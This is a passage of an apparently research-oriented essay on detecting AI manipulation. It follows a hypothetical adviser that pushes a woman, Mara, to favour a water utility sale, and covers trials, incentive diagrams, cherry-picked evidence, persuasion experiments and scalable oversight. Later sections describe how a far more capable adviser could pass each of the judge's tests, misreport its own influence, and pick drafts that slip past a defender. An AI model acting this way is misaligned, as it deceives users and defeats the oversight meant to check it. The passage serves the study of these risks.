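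Trials that measure belief on a scale have the same problem. If an adviser moved people by 10 points on average, it might have moved everyone by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all.

### Making the trial fit Mara

The range also depends on which people the judge compares Mara with. Suppose that half the people in the trial rent their homes and half own them. Among renters, 80% favour the sale with the adviser and 10% favour it without. Among owners, 40% favour it either way. The overall figures are still 60% and 25%. If Mara rents, the chance that the adviser made the difference is at least 88%. If she owns her home, it could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the adviser may have had no effect on owners, or may have persuaded some and put off an equal number.

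A judge should therefore look for people who resemble Mara in ways that probably affect how she responds, such as her initial belief and her knowledge of water prices. He should choose these features before he sees the results, because with enough ways to divide people, he could probably find a group that supports either verdict.

Mara also chose to use the adviser, whereas the researchers assigned people to it. People who seek out an adviser may be more open to its arguments than people assigned to one. Comparing users with non-users without a trial would be worse. People who were already warming to the sale may be more likely to ask the adviser about it, and their change of mind would then seem to be caused by the adviser.

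A trial's control group determines the baseline. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, the control group talked to the AI about something unrelated, which is close to no contact. In the DeepMind experiments, the control group read cards that favoured one side. To find out whether the adviser's methods mattered, the judge needs a third group that gets the same facts from a plain document, with an explanation of how they were chosen.

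Suppose that 50% of the people in the third group come to favour the sale. Then the chance that the document would not have converted someone who changed their mind with the adviser is between 17% (10/60) and 83% (50/60). So even a judge who knows that the adviser probably changed Mara's mind may be unable to tell whether its methods did, or whether she would have changed it after reading the same facts on paper.

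A separate trial for each version of the adviser would help, because version A might change about as many minds as the document while version C changed many more. These trials would take time and money, and the researchers would be deliberately exposing people to manipulation. They would have to explain this to the participants afterwards and correct any false claims.

### Simulated copies of a person

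A simulation could in principle provide the observation that every trial lacks. The judge could give a language model a detailed description of Mara as she was before the first conversation and ask what she would believe after three weeks without the adviser. Running the simulation hundreds of times, with different newspapers and neighbours, would give a range of answers.

The evidence on how well such simulations match real people is mixed. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and other researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to answer a standard social survey as each person. The model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In 2025 Olivier Toubia and other researchers compared people with their simulated counterparts across 19 studies and found an average correlation of only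 about 0.2.

A simulation can match many of Mara's answers because most people like her would give the same ones. The correlation shows whether the simulation can tell her apart from other people, which the judge needs more because he could get the typical answer from the control group.

A correlation of 0.2 doesn't help much in predicting one person's belief. Suppose people's beliefs without the adviser would have a standard deviation of 25 points. A prediction that correlates with those beliefs at 0.2 leaves a typical error of 25 × √(1 − 0.2²), or about 24.5 points. Even at 0.5, the error is about 22 points. The judge could say little more than that Mara's belief would probably have been within 40 or 50 points of the prediction.

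Predicting how far an influence would move someone isn't any easier, as the language models in the study by Shen and colleagues showed.

The judge can check the simulation's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the actual beliefs of the control group, who never talked to the adviser. Suppose the simulation identifies a quarter of the people in the trial as likely to change their minds without the adviser, and Mara isn't one of them. The judge must then decide how much weight to give this result.

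- With a correlation of 0.2, the control group would show that 40% of those it picked came round, and 20% of the others. If 58% of the others favoured the sale after talking to the adviser, the chance that it made the difference for Mara would be at least 66%.
- With a correlation of 0.6, the shares would be 70% and 10%. If 55% of the others favoured the sale after talking to the adviser, the chance would be at least 82%.

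A weak simulation improves slightly on the original minimum of 58%, and a good one improves on it a lot. Even a perfect simulation would only show what Mara would have believed without the adviser. To find out whether the adviser's methods mattered, the judge would also need to simulate her reading the plain document, and check those predictions against what people who read it believed.

Whoever builds the copy must use only information from before the first conversation, or the copy will include the influence that the judge is trying to remove. That may be hard if the adviser's log is the best record of how Mara thinks. Keeping the copy afterwards is also risky, because if it can predict what she would have believed without the adviser, somebody could test messages on it until they found one that would change her mind.

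## Examining the influencer's aims and its selection of evidence

Mara's memory, her endorsement and any estimate of what she would otherwise have believed are all uncertain, and the adviser may have influenced the first two. The judge can also examine what the adviser stood to gain from changing her belief, whether it behaved as though it was trying to change it, and how it chose what to tell her. Most of this evidence is in the operator's records, and one examination can cover everyone who used the adviser.

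### Four questions about an influencer

Carroll and colleagues, whose discussion of harm came up under the counterfactual test, describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes:

- incentives: whether changing people would improve the system's score in training
- intent: whether the system behaves as if it were planning to change them
- covertness: how far people are unaware of what it is doing to them
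- harm: whether the change is bad for them

Testing for covertness or harm raises the same problems as the earlier tests. To find out whether Mara knew what the adviser was doing, the judge has to ask her, and the question may prompt her to say that the adviser influenced her. Judging harm requires people to agree on which changes of political opinion are bad. Some researchers avoid this by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would make a program that chooses maths exercises for students manipulative, although it is useful only because it changes what they believe about maths.

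Tests of the influencer's incentives and intent depend less on Mara. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, used both to interpret amendments that the European Parliament had adopted that June. The amendments would have banned certain harmful uses of "purposefully manipulative" techniques without defining the phrase. The researchers suggested looking for systems that are rewarded for changing people, aim to change them and leave them largely unaware of how. They acknowledged that covertness is only a rough guide, since guilt trips can manipulate people openly. They also wanted the ban to cover changes in preferences, because a system can alter what someone wants long before she acts on it.

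### Whether the adviser gains from a changed belief

Carroll and colleagues describe a tool for finding incentives, the causal influence diagram. It shows a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the score that training pushes the system to increase, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path of arrows runs from the decisions through some part of the world to the score, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over that part. Suppose the operator trained Mara's adviser to win support for the sale:

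messages → Mara's belief about bills → her support for the sale → score

Mara's belief is on the causal path from the adviser's messages to its score, so the adviser can gain by changing her belief, with good evidence or bad. If the operator had instead scored each answer against the water company's accounts, the messages would still affect her belief, but her belief would not affect the score.

The period over which the system is scored also matters, as it did for the simulated recommenders. An adviser scored on Mara's opinion after three weeks has a reason to use the first week to make her easier to persuade later, while one scored on each reply doesn't.

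Anyone judging a language model's aims needs to look at all of its training. The model may have learned manipulative habits from internet text, even if nobody rewarded them. If human raters then scored its answers, it had an incentive to win their approval by whatever means worked. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this incentive might explain why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong.

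Drawing the diagram also takes judgement, because somebody has to decide whether Mara's belief about bills and her trust in the adviser are one item or two. The system may divide up her mind in some other way. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet applied the diagrams to language models.

Even a correct diagram doesn't prove manipulation. With too little data or training, a system may never learn to exploit an incentive, and in principle a system with random settings could manipulate people by chance. Carroll and colleagues still expect much of the manipulation AI systems learn to come from training incentives, so an incentive is a good reason to search the log closely.

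The judge can learn more from the absence of an incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to something it values. If nothing the adviser pursued depended on Mara's belief, the adviser did not intend to change it. To establish this, the operator would have to show what the trained system actually pursues, which may differ from what the operator meant to reward.

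### Whether it acted on the incentive

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require the system to have a mind like ours. They cite a definition by Ashton, one of the paper's authors, with four conditions, which the judge could apply to version B as follows:

1. The adviser could have acted differently. It had evidence against the sale and could have mentioned it.
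2. It could observe the result, because Mara kept telling it what she thought.
3. It foresaw that leaving the evidence out would raise her estimate.
4. It benefited from the higher estimate, as the diagram shows.

The third condition is the hardest to establish because nobody can directly observe what a language model predicts about a user. Researchers are working on ways to inspect models' internal states.

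The judge could learn something by testing copies of the adviser. Kenton and other researchers define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose one test user cares only about prices and another only about water quality. An adviser that talks about water quality to the second user is being relevant. But if it has evidence for and against the sale on both subjects and gives each user only the evidence for it, it is adapting to keep its influence. The judge could also tell a copy that its operator now opposes the sale. If the copy then picks evidence against the sale, the operator's goal is determining the selection.

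A rule could ignore intent. United States law requires market manipulation to be intentional, but British law does not. Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would cover accidents, such as a system doing something manipulative once while trying random actions. But an accidentally one-sided account would mislead Mara just as much as a deliberate one.

### An adviser with no stake in the answer

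If the problem is that the adviser gains from Mara's conclusion, one remedy is to build an adviser that gives her relevant information without optimising for what she ends up believing or wanting. The path-specific method of Farquhar and colleagues, described under the counterfactual test, is one way to remove the adviser's reward for influencing her beliefs or desires.

Byrnes thinks this fits people's intuitions about manipulation well, but he rejects it in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to people, especially truths about making AI safe. A good teacher notices when a student is confused, tries another example and plans the next lesson around the mistake. All of that is optimisation aimed at what the student will believe, and beliefs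 affect what people want. Suppose Mara assumes that a sale caused bills to fall because they fell after it. An adviser with no interest in her conclusions might mention other causes once and move on without her learning anything. Byrnes wants something more like a disagreeable nerd who keeps looking for a clearer way to put things until she understands.

The commenter mentioned earlier would have the AI aim for people's understanding and leave the conclusion to them. As a diagram, this would be:

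messages → Mara's understanding of the evidence → score

Mara's understanding → Mara's belief

Mara's belief no longer affects the score. The operator could test her on how many towns saw bills fall and what the best argument against the sale is. Her marks would be the same whether her belief ended at 30% or 83%, so the adviser would have a reason to teach her well and no reason to push her towards a particular view. The test would have to be fair, because questions about only the favourable towns would give the adviser a reason to push her again. The adviser would also have to stop when Mara fully understood a sound argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice. People would therefore sometimes reject true and important conclusions, though that may be worth accepting.

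A second commenter would let an AI influence people's beliefs on questions they have asked, but not plan for what they will do as a result. The adviser could try hard to estimate Mara's future bills accurately, but would have to ignore how the estimate would affect her vote. If it thought something else mattered, it would have to say so openly, in an argument she could follow. The commenter's example is an AI that helps a company write rules for AI behaviour. It may leave a note explaining why it thinks a rule is risky, but it shouldn't slant its summary to get a different rule.

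Neither suggestion deals well with experiences that change someone's values, because the order of the experiences can decide where she ends up. Another comment returns to the idea of consulting many possible future selves, from the report by Christiano and colleagues. Suppose an AI can offer someone a series of experiences that make her care more about cats or more about dogs, each with half the effect of the one before, so that whoever chooses the order largely chooses the outcome. If the AI does only what her possible future selves would approve of on balance, and experiences of both kinds are equally likely, she stays about where she was. If there is only one powerful experience, and it favours cats, she might move half as far as it would take her. But that depends on how much weight her futures with and without the experience get, which somebody has to choose.

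Another commenter points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist looks just like Byrnes's disagreeable nerd. Both want you to understand and keep trying, and neither can easily tell which one he is. Good intentions therefore aren't enough to clear an influencer. The judge also has to look at what it told people and what it left out.

### Leaving out true facts

True statements can mislead people effectively. Carroll and colleagues note that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes.

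In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a model restricted to accurate claims still raised belief in conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points on average, roughly a third of the effect without the restriction. A model arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11 points. The researchers think the restricted model was "paltering", or using true statements to mislead. It could lead people to a false conclusion by emphasising suggestive facts, omitting their context or placing two facts side by side to imply a connection.

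What if the influencer sincerely believes the conclusion? In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2023), the ethicist Hugh Breakey imagines Anna, who is pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that she expects would mislead him into opposing her, so she keeps them to herself. Everything she tells him is true and, in her view, so is the conclusion. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". It requires that:

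- the persuader is trying to convince the listener of something;
- she believes it is true and justified;
- she knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it;
- she deliberately leaves the fact out, because she fears it would mislead him;
- he has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

Breakey thinks this is wrong because it disrespects Bob's autonomy in three ways. Bob did not consent to it, and Anna's strategy works only if he doesn't know. She has also decided that he would reason badly, so she secretly does part of his reasoning for him. And the choices he makes because of the belief are less his own. The belief is also fragile, since Bob may abandon it as soon as he hears the missing fact. Anna could also be wrong, and by hiding the best objection she loses the chance to find out.

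One could reply that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and can look things up, but we don't excuse a liar because the victim could have checked. Breakey answers that Bob doesn't know what information he lacks. People who want to persuade us usually present themselves as honest and well informed, so we have no reason to suspect that they have left out half of the case.

Another defence is that hiding evidence sometimes leads people to the truth. Courts, for instance, keep a defendant's past misconduct from jurors in case they give it too much weight. But jurors know such rules exist, and Breakey thinks most would accept them for the sake of a correct verdict. He allows that a persuader might be justified in hiding evidence in a rare emergency, but not in ordinary life.

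Much one-sided speech is acceptable on this account. We expect salespeople and politicians to give only their own side. A speaker with only five minutes may give just her best arguments, and nobody has to repeat facts the listener already knows. One-sidedness causes more trouble when the speaker's role is unclear. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect him to tell you about a fault he wouldn't mention to a stranger.

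In version B, Mara asked for help making up her mind, so she had no reason to expect only one side. The adviser had three weeks, so lack of time is no excuse either. Breakey's definition applies if the adviser believed the sale would lower bills. It doesn't apply if the adviser had no view or believed the opposite, but that hardly excuses the adviser, because Breakey says conduct outside his definition can still be wrong, possibly for the same reasons.

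### Six items out of twelve

The earlier calculation for version B used ten towns. Suppose instead that the adviser's file holds twelve true, equally strong pieces of evidence, six for the sale and six against. Each piece for the sale multiplies by 1.5 the odds that a sale would lower bills, and each piece against divides those odds by 1.5.

The adviser shows Mara the six favourable items, which multiply her odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and raise her probability from 30% to 83%. The six it left out would have divided her odds by the same factor and returned her probability to 30%.

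As with the three towns, Mara should consider that the adviser went looking for these items. How much weight they deserve depends on how many the adviser had to choose from.

Suppose each item of evidence has a 60% chance of favouring the sale if sales lower bills and a 40% chance if they don't, so each favourable item multiplies the odds that sales lower bills by 1.5. The adviser searches until it has six favourable items.

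| Items available | Chance of finding six if sales lower bills | Chance of finding six if they don't | What Mara should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83% |
| 12 | 84% | 33% | 52% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 87% | 33% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 30% |

An adviser that can search every published report on water prices probably has dozens of items to choose from. It would find six favourable ones whether or not the sale was a good idea, so a listener who knows how it chose them should barely change their belief. If Mara also learned that the file held exactly twelve items and that the adviser had shown her every favourable one, she could infer that the other six were unfavourable and return to 30% without having read them.

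Mara can correct for the selection if she knows the rule behind it, even if nobody tells her what is missing. A notice saying "I only pass on evidence in favour of the sale" would let her do this in theory. In practice she might not discount the evidence enough, since people often keep a belief after losing their reasons for it.

In real cases, items of evidence can also overlap. If four of the six items are news reports about the same study, they count for little more than one item, and the judge has to group them before doing any arithmetic.

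### Finding what the adviser left out

The judge can look for omissions by listing all the relevant evidence and marking which items the adviser used. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes instructions for such an audit, in a game where a persuader argues about a criminal charge. The auditor receives the persuader's arguments and a numbered list of the real evidence. For each item the persuader used, the auditor has to quote the words that rely on it. The auditor also lists any invented facts, such as a witness or document that is not in the evidence.

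For version B, the audit would show six items used, six unused and none invented. For version C, it would find the false deadline. Under the instructions, an item counts once however often the persuader repeats it, and a distorted version of a real item doesn't count as an invention, so a judge would need to record repetition and exaggeration separately.

The list has to be complete, and perhaps only the adviser's operator knows everything the adviser had. Breakey's account also requires the persuader to have known about the missing fact. The most useful records would therefore be the adviser's searches and the documents it opened. If it opened a report on towns where bills rose and never mentioned it, the judge can ask about that specific omission.

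Checking claims one at a time works less well. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) lets AI judges mark a claim as "conflicting" if it is literally true but leaves out context that would change the impression it gives. But according to the paper's full title, language models under-use verdicts that favour neither side. Someone who relied on such a model might see many of the adviser's selective claims labelled as supported.

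### A check over many conversations

In version B, one log would be enough if the judge also had the file, because someone drawing six of the twelve items at random would have only a 1 in 924 chance of getting all six favourable ones. But a more careful adviser would include some evidence against the sale and lean only slightly in its favour.

To detect a slight lean, the judge can find each point in the logs where the adviser could have mentioned either a fact for the sale or an equally strong and relevant fact against it, and count how often it chose the favourable one. Suppose a balanced adviser would do so half the time. If Mara's adviser chose the favourable fact 6 times out of 10, that is very weak evidence of a lean, because a balanced adviser would do so at least that often about 38% of the time. But if it chose the favourable fact 64 times out of 100 across many conversations, a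 balanced adviser would do so at least that often only about 0.3% of the time.

A slight lean is therefore hard to detect from one conversation, but it can still matter to the person being influenced. If each item multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, six items for the sale and four against would take Mara from 30% to 49%.

Suppose an adviser chooses the favourable fact 64% of the time, and the judge is willing to wrongly accuse a balanced adviser in only about 1 case in 100. With ten choices, the judge would need at least nine favourable ones to make an accusation, and would catch the biased adviser about 8% of the time. With 100 choices, he would need at least 62, and would catch the biased adviser about 70% of the time.

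All this depends on the neutral rate, which is how often a fair adviser would choose the favourable fact. That rate is 50% only if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the evidence mostly favours the sale, a fair adviser will mention favourable facts more often, just as a fair summary of the research on smoking will mostly describe its dangers. At a neutral rate of 60%, a fair adviser would choose the favourable fact 64 or more times out of 100 about a quarter of the time. At 70%, 64 would be slightly low. Someone therefore has to estimate the balance of the evidence before the judge can say whether the adviser departed from it, and the two sides in the dispute will probably disagree about that estimate too.

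Users' questions can also shift the rate. A user who asks about the benefits of a sale will hear about benefits, so the judge should leave those answers out when calculating it.

The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent. If the adviser learned one favourable story and told it to forty people, that is closer to one choice than to forty. If the 100 choices amounted to only 25 independent ones, the equivalent result would be 16 out of 25, which a balanced adviser would reach or exceed about 11% of the time.

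An adviser could also pass the check by choosing strong facts for the sale and weak ones against it. Three facts that each double Mara's odds and three that each divide them by 1.1 make an even count, but together they would take her from 30% to 72%. The judge has to compare the strength of the facts as well as their number.

An investigator can avoid estimating the neutral rate by putting the same questions to two copies of the adviser, one with the operator's instructions about the sale and one without. If the first chose the favourable fact 64 times out of 100 and the second 50 times, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a fixed neutral rate, because both figures are uncertain. With 400 choices from each copy and the same percentages, the probability would fall below one in 10,000. The comparison would show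 what the instructions changed, but it would miss any bias that both copies learned in training.

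## When the influencer far outthinks the judge

To check how an adviser chose its evidence, the judge has to know which facts were relevant, how strong each one was and what a fair adviser would have said. He can do this if he understands the subject about as well as the adviser does. An adviser that is much better than the judge at predicting and steering people could work out the result of each test before messaging Mara.

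### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The best evidence on the size of the gap today comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated her agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated her agreement again. The persuader was an AI model or a human, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something that wasn't political.

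The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Some debaters returned for the second experiment with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments.

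In the first two experiments, the AI models moved people about 14 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the control group. The table shows how much less other persuaders moved people than the AI did in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Points behind the AI |
|---|---|
| Debaters | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | 4.2 |

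The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

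### What these experiments show about unlimited persuasion

The AI's influence in these experiments had limits. Just over half of the opponents who talked to it still didn't support the proposal, and most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

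The AI's lead also seems to come from speed rather than any special insight into people. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Limits on speed and length removed its lead and cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), suggested a different explanation. People took a quiz for a reward while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude was more persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong, and the researchers thought this might be because it expressed more conviction. In the newer experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this difference did not reduce its lead.

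Claude also became less persuasive over repeated interactions in the quiz study, while the humans did not. So three weeks with an adviser might not persuade Mara much more than one long conversation would. Hackenburg and the other researchers leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

The newer experiments have other limits. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive. The canvassers had to type, and nobody could paste in prepared text. The experiments also don't establish an upper limit on AI persuasion. In the first three, the researchers told the models to persuade by giving information, so they did not test what a model could do with months of access to one person and no restrictions on its methods.

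Speed is less of an advantage against a judge than against Mara, because the judge can take his time. At 37 claims per conversation, 21 conversations would contain 777 claims. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 130 hours, which is tedious but possible, and software could do much of it. Mara can't be expected to do this herself. In the experiments, whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

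The judge would be much worse off if the adviser understood more as well as thinking faster, because extra time does not help someone who can't follow the argument.

### How a stronger influencer could pass each test

**The process test.** Suppose the adviser gives Mara a forty-page statistical analysis predicting that a sale will lower bills. Every figure is correct, but one step assumes that the towns that sold their utilities were otherwise like the towns that didn't. In fact, towns whose costs were already falling found it easier to attract a buyer. A statistician would probably catch this error. But if the adviser is far more capable than any statistician, its analysis may contain a flaw that no human would catch, and a judge who reads the log will find only evidence and reasoning.

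A rule against any argument that the judge or Mara can't follow would exclude sound but difficult arguments, and people already accept many conclusions from doctors and engineers that they can't check. If the judge allowed such arguments, Mara's belief would rest on trust in the adviser, and the judge would have to find out whether the adviser deserved it.

**The outcome test.** An adviser that can predict how Mara will reflect on a new belief can choose changes she will endorse. If it knows that the judge will wait four weeks, show her the opposing case and reveal the adviser's methods, it can simulate those steps and drop any approach that would fail. Asking what she would have accepted beforehand avoids the problem with hindsight, but the adviser can predict that too.

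If careful reflection would always lead Mara to the same view, then her still endorsing the belief after hearing everything is a good reason to think nothing has gone wrong. But she may be able to reach either of two opposite views and endorse it sincerely. Suppose the three weeks could go 100 ways, all fair enough to pass the test, and 40 would leave her in favour of the sale and 60 against it. A source that didn't care about the result would lead her to favour the sale 40% of the time. An adviser that wanted the sale and could foresee the results would choose one of the 40 every time, and she would still endorse her view.

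The counterfactual test requires the judge to know what a disinterested source would have led Mara to believe. Trials give only a range for what one person would believe, and a simulation is useful only if it predicts her well. If the adviser has the only good enough model of Mara, the judge has to ask the adviser. It might answer that she would have reached 80% without it, which would make it responsible for only 3 points of the 53-point change in her belief.

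The judge could check the adviser's predictions against a control group, as he would for a simulation, but the adviser may be able to tell which predictions he can check. It could be accurate about everyone in the control group and wrong about Mara, because nobody can observe what she would have believed otherwise.

### Defence by an equally capable system

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report on the diamond in the vault, published a story about a future in which AI systems run most of the economy and people can no longer check their work. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, asked him online what would stop people from going mad as everyone aimed AI-written propaganda at everyone else.

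Christiano expected automated systems to read most messages before the recipient did, explain what the sender was trying to achieve, and block or correct the message if necessary. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. An attacker chooses a message because it predicts the target will make a mistake after reading it, and a defender that predicts equally well will foresee the same mistake. Human judges would not need to match the strongest AI if they had the help of a system that did.

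His clearest case is an attacker that writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best. Suppose Mara's adviser drafts ten versions of each reply, any of which an honest adviser might have sent. Half would raise her estimate and half would lower it, typically by a fifth of a percentage point for someone at 50%. If the adviser picked a draft at random each time, the effects would mostly cancel out, and after 210 replies she would probably be within a few points of 30%. If it always sent the most favourable of the ten, she would end at 83%.

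No single reply would look suspicious, but a defender that measured each reply's effect as accurately as the adviser did would see them all pushing the same way. After four replies, the total push would typically be so large that an honest adviser would produce it only about one time in 1,000. A defender whose predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.3, about as well as the weaker language models in the study by Shen and colleagues, would need about 44 replies, which would still take only four or five days.

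This assumes the adviser ignores the defender. An adviser that knew how the defender scored messages could write more drafts, keep ten that the defender would score as neutral, and send the most favourable of those. The table shows where Mara would end up.

| Correlation between the defender's predictions and the real effects | Share of the push that gets through | Mara's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
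| 0.3 | 95% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 55% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |

The figures are invented, but they show why Christiano's argument works only if the defender is very nearly the adviser's equal. A defender whose predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.9 would be extraordinarily good by current standards, yet the adviser could still move Mara by 25 points.

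Christiano acknowledged that defenders have to guard against every kind of attack, but he thought they also have some advantages. People can ignore messages from strangers. Senders may have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, so an attack costs them something even if the defender notices it only afterwards, or only occasionally. He compared the problem to cybersecurity and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to handle, though not especially hard in principle.

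Someone also has to supply the equally capable defender. If one company has the most capable system and uses it to influence people, the judge has no equal to turn to for help. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the related worry that companies building the most persuasive systems could tilt a public argument by choosing which positions their models argue for.

### Errors that nobody can identify

Dai asked how the defence would handle a subtler attack. In his example, he tells his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, for a long time if necessary, until Christiano adopts some religion or moral theory and starts spreading it. The messages would look like a normal conversation between friends about what is right.

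Dai considered a solution in which Christiano's system would learn what Dai would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But then Dai might honestly change his mind in a direction the system did not expect, and his own AI would have to warn him that telling Christiano could get him blocked. People's moral views would come to depend on what the filters let through. If the filters were wrong, they could be impossible to fix, because anyone who argued for a change would look like an attacker.

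Christiano replied that he would look at the effects of a message rather than at whether the speaker seemed compromised. If a message contained a false claim, the defender could explain the mistake. Dai answered that the claim might be a philosophical one that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognise as false. To recognise such claims reliably, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning lead to true conclusions in philosophy, which nobody knows.

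The attacker doesn't know this either, but it only has to predict which argument will convince the target. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction, so Christiano's argument holds to that extent. The defender still can't tell whether the target ought to be convinced, and the judge needs to know that to separate manipulation from persuasion.

This isn't a serious difficulty for Mara's estimate of her bills, because a capable defender could examine the records of other towns. But suppose the adviser persuades her that it doesn't matter who owns the water supply as long as everyone gets clean water at a fair price. The defender might predict with certainty that this argument will change her mind, but it couldn't learn from any record whether the argument is right.

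Christiano described a similar limit. A defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a conclusion, but it can't always tell whether a strong push is suspicious or just what honest reasoning would produce, because it doesn't see the drafts the attacker rejected. The judge could partly fix this by requiring the operator to keep every draft. In the example above, the record would show the adviser choosing the most favourable of ten drafts 210 times in a row. The record wouldn't help if the adviser made the choice internally and wrote only one draft.

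Christiano also suggested that people could put off hard moral questions until the period of rapid technological change was over. Until then, they could tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He was not sure that people would wait, or that communities could trust each other again afterwards. Dai worried that people trying to protect their values would lock in whatever they currently believed, because they couldn't tell drift from progress. Postponing the question wouldn't help Mara if the council votes next month.

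### A model of a distorted judgement

During the exchange, Christiano set out a simple model of how an AI could rely on someone's judgement while an attacker tries to distort it.

- X is the judgement the person would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement she actually reaches.
- X″ is the AI's best guess about X after it has seen X′.
- M is a message the attacker sends to change X′, hoping to change X″ as well.

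Christiano argued that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that the attacker sent M, the attacker can't predictably push X″ in any direction. If the attacker could predict that the AI's guess would rise, the AI could predict this too and would already have raised its guess.

Suppose Mara has an AI assistant of her own, which estimates a 40% chance that she would favour the sale after ideal deliberation. Her actual opinion matches her ideal one 80% of the time. The assistant should raise its estimate to 73% if she says she favours the sale and lower it to 14% if she says she opposes it.

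The attacker then sends her a message that makes almost anyone favour the sale. After reading it, she'll favour the sale 95% of the time if her ideal self would, and 90% of the time if her ideal self wouldn't. The chance that she says yes rises from 44% to 92%. An assistant that doesn't know about the message will still raise its estimate that her ideal self would favour the sale to 73% when she says yes, and its estimate will average 68%. An assistant that knows about the message and its effect will raise its estimate only to 41% when she says yes and lower it to 25% when she says no, so its average stays at 40%.

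The attacker has still done some damage. Before the message, the assistant could learn a lot about what Mara would want on reflection by asking her, but afterwards it can learn very little that way. An attacker that only wanted to make her opinion useless as evidence would have succeeded.

Christiano listed some ways in which reality is more complicated than the model.

- Nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, so it isn't clear what X is.
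- An AI that defers to people would not treat their judgements only as evidence. Mara might not want an assistant that discounts her opinion whenever it thinks somebody has influenced her.
- Other people's opinions are also evidence about X, and the attacker may know things about those people that the AI doesn't.

When the influencer is far more capable, the hardest condition to meet is that the AI knows what the attacker knows. An assistant that can't tell what the message does to Mara is in the same position as the assistant that went to 73%.

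### Experiments with weak judges

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), researchers in scalable oversight try to design procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. One of the main proposals is debate, in which two copies of a strong AI argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The judge might not find the flaw in the forty-page analysis, but he may recognise it once a debater points it out. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single strong AI argues for one answer.

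In 2024 two groups, led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton, found that listening to stronger models could make a judge more accurate. Later work measured how this changes as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave models Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If E_H is the rating of the stronger system trying to defeat oversight and E_G the rating of the overseer, the overseer's chance of winning is:

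p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points below the other has a 9% chance. These ratings measure skill at the particular oversight game, which may rise more slowly than general ability. In debates over questions from a test of common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge, but more capable judges were better at judging. So a judge can improve his position by getting better at judging, even if he can't match the debaters. On another set of questions, however, more capable judges hardly did better.

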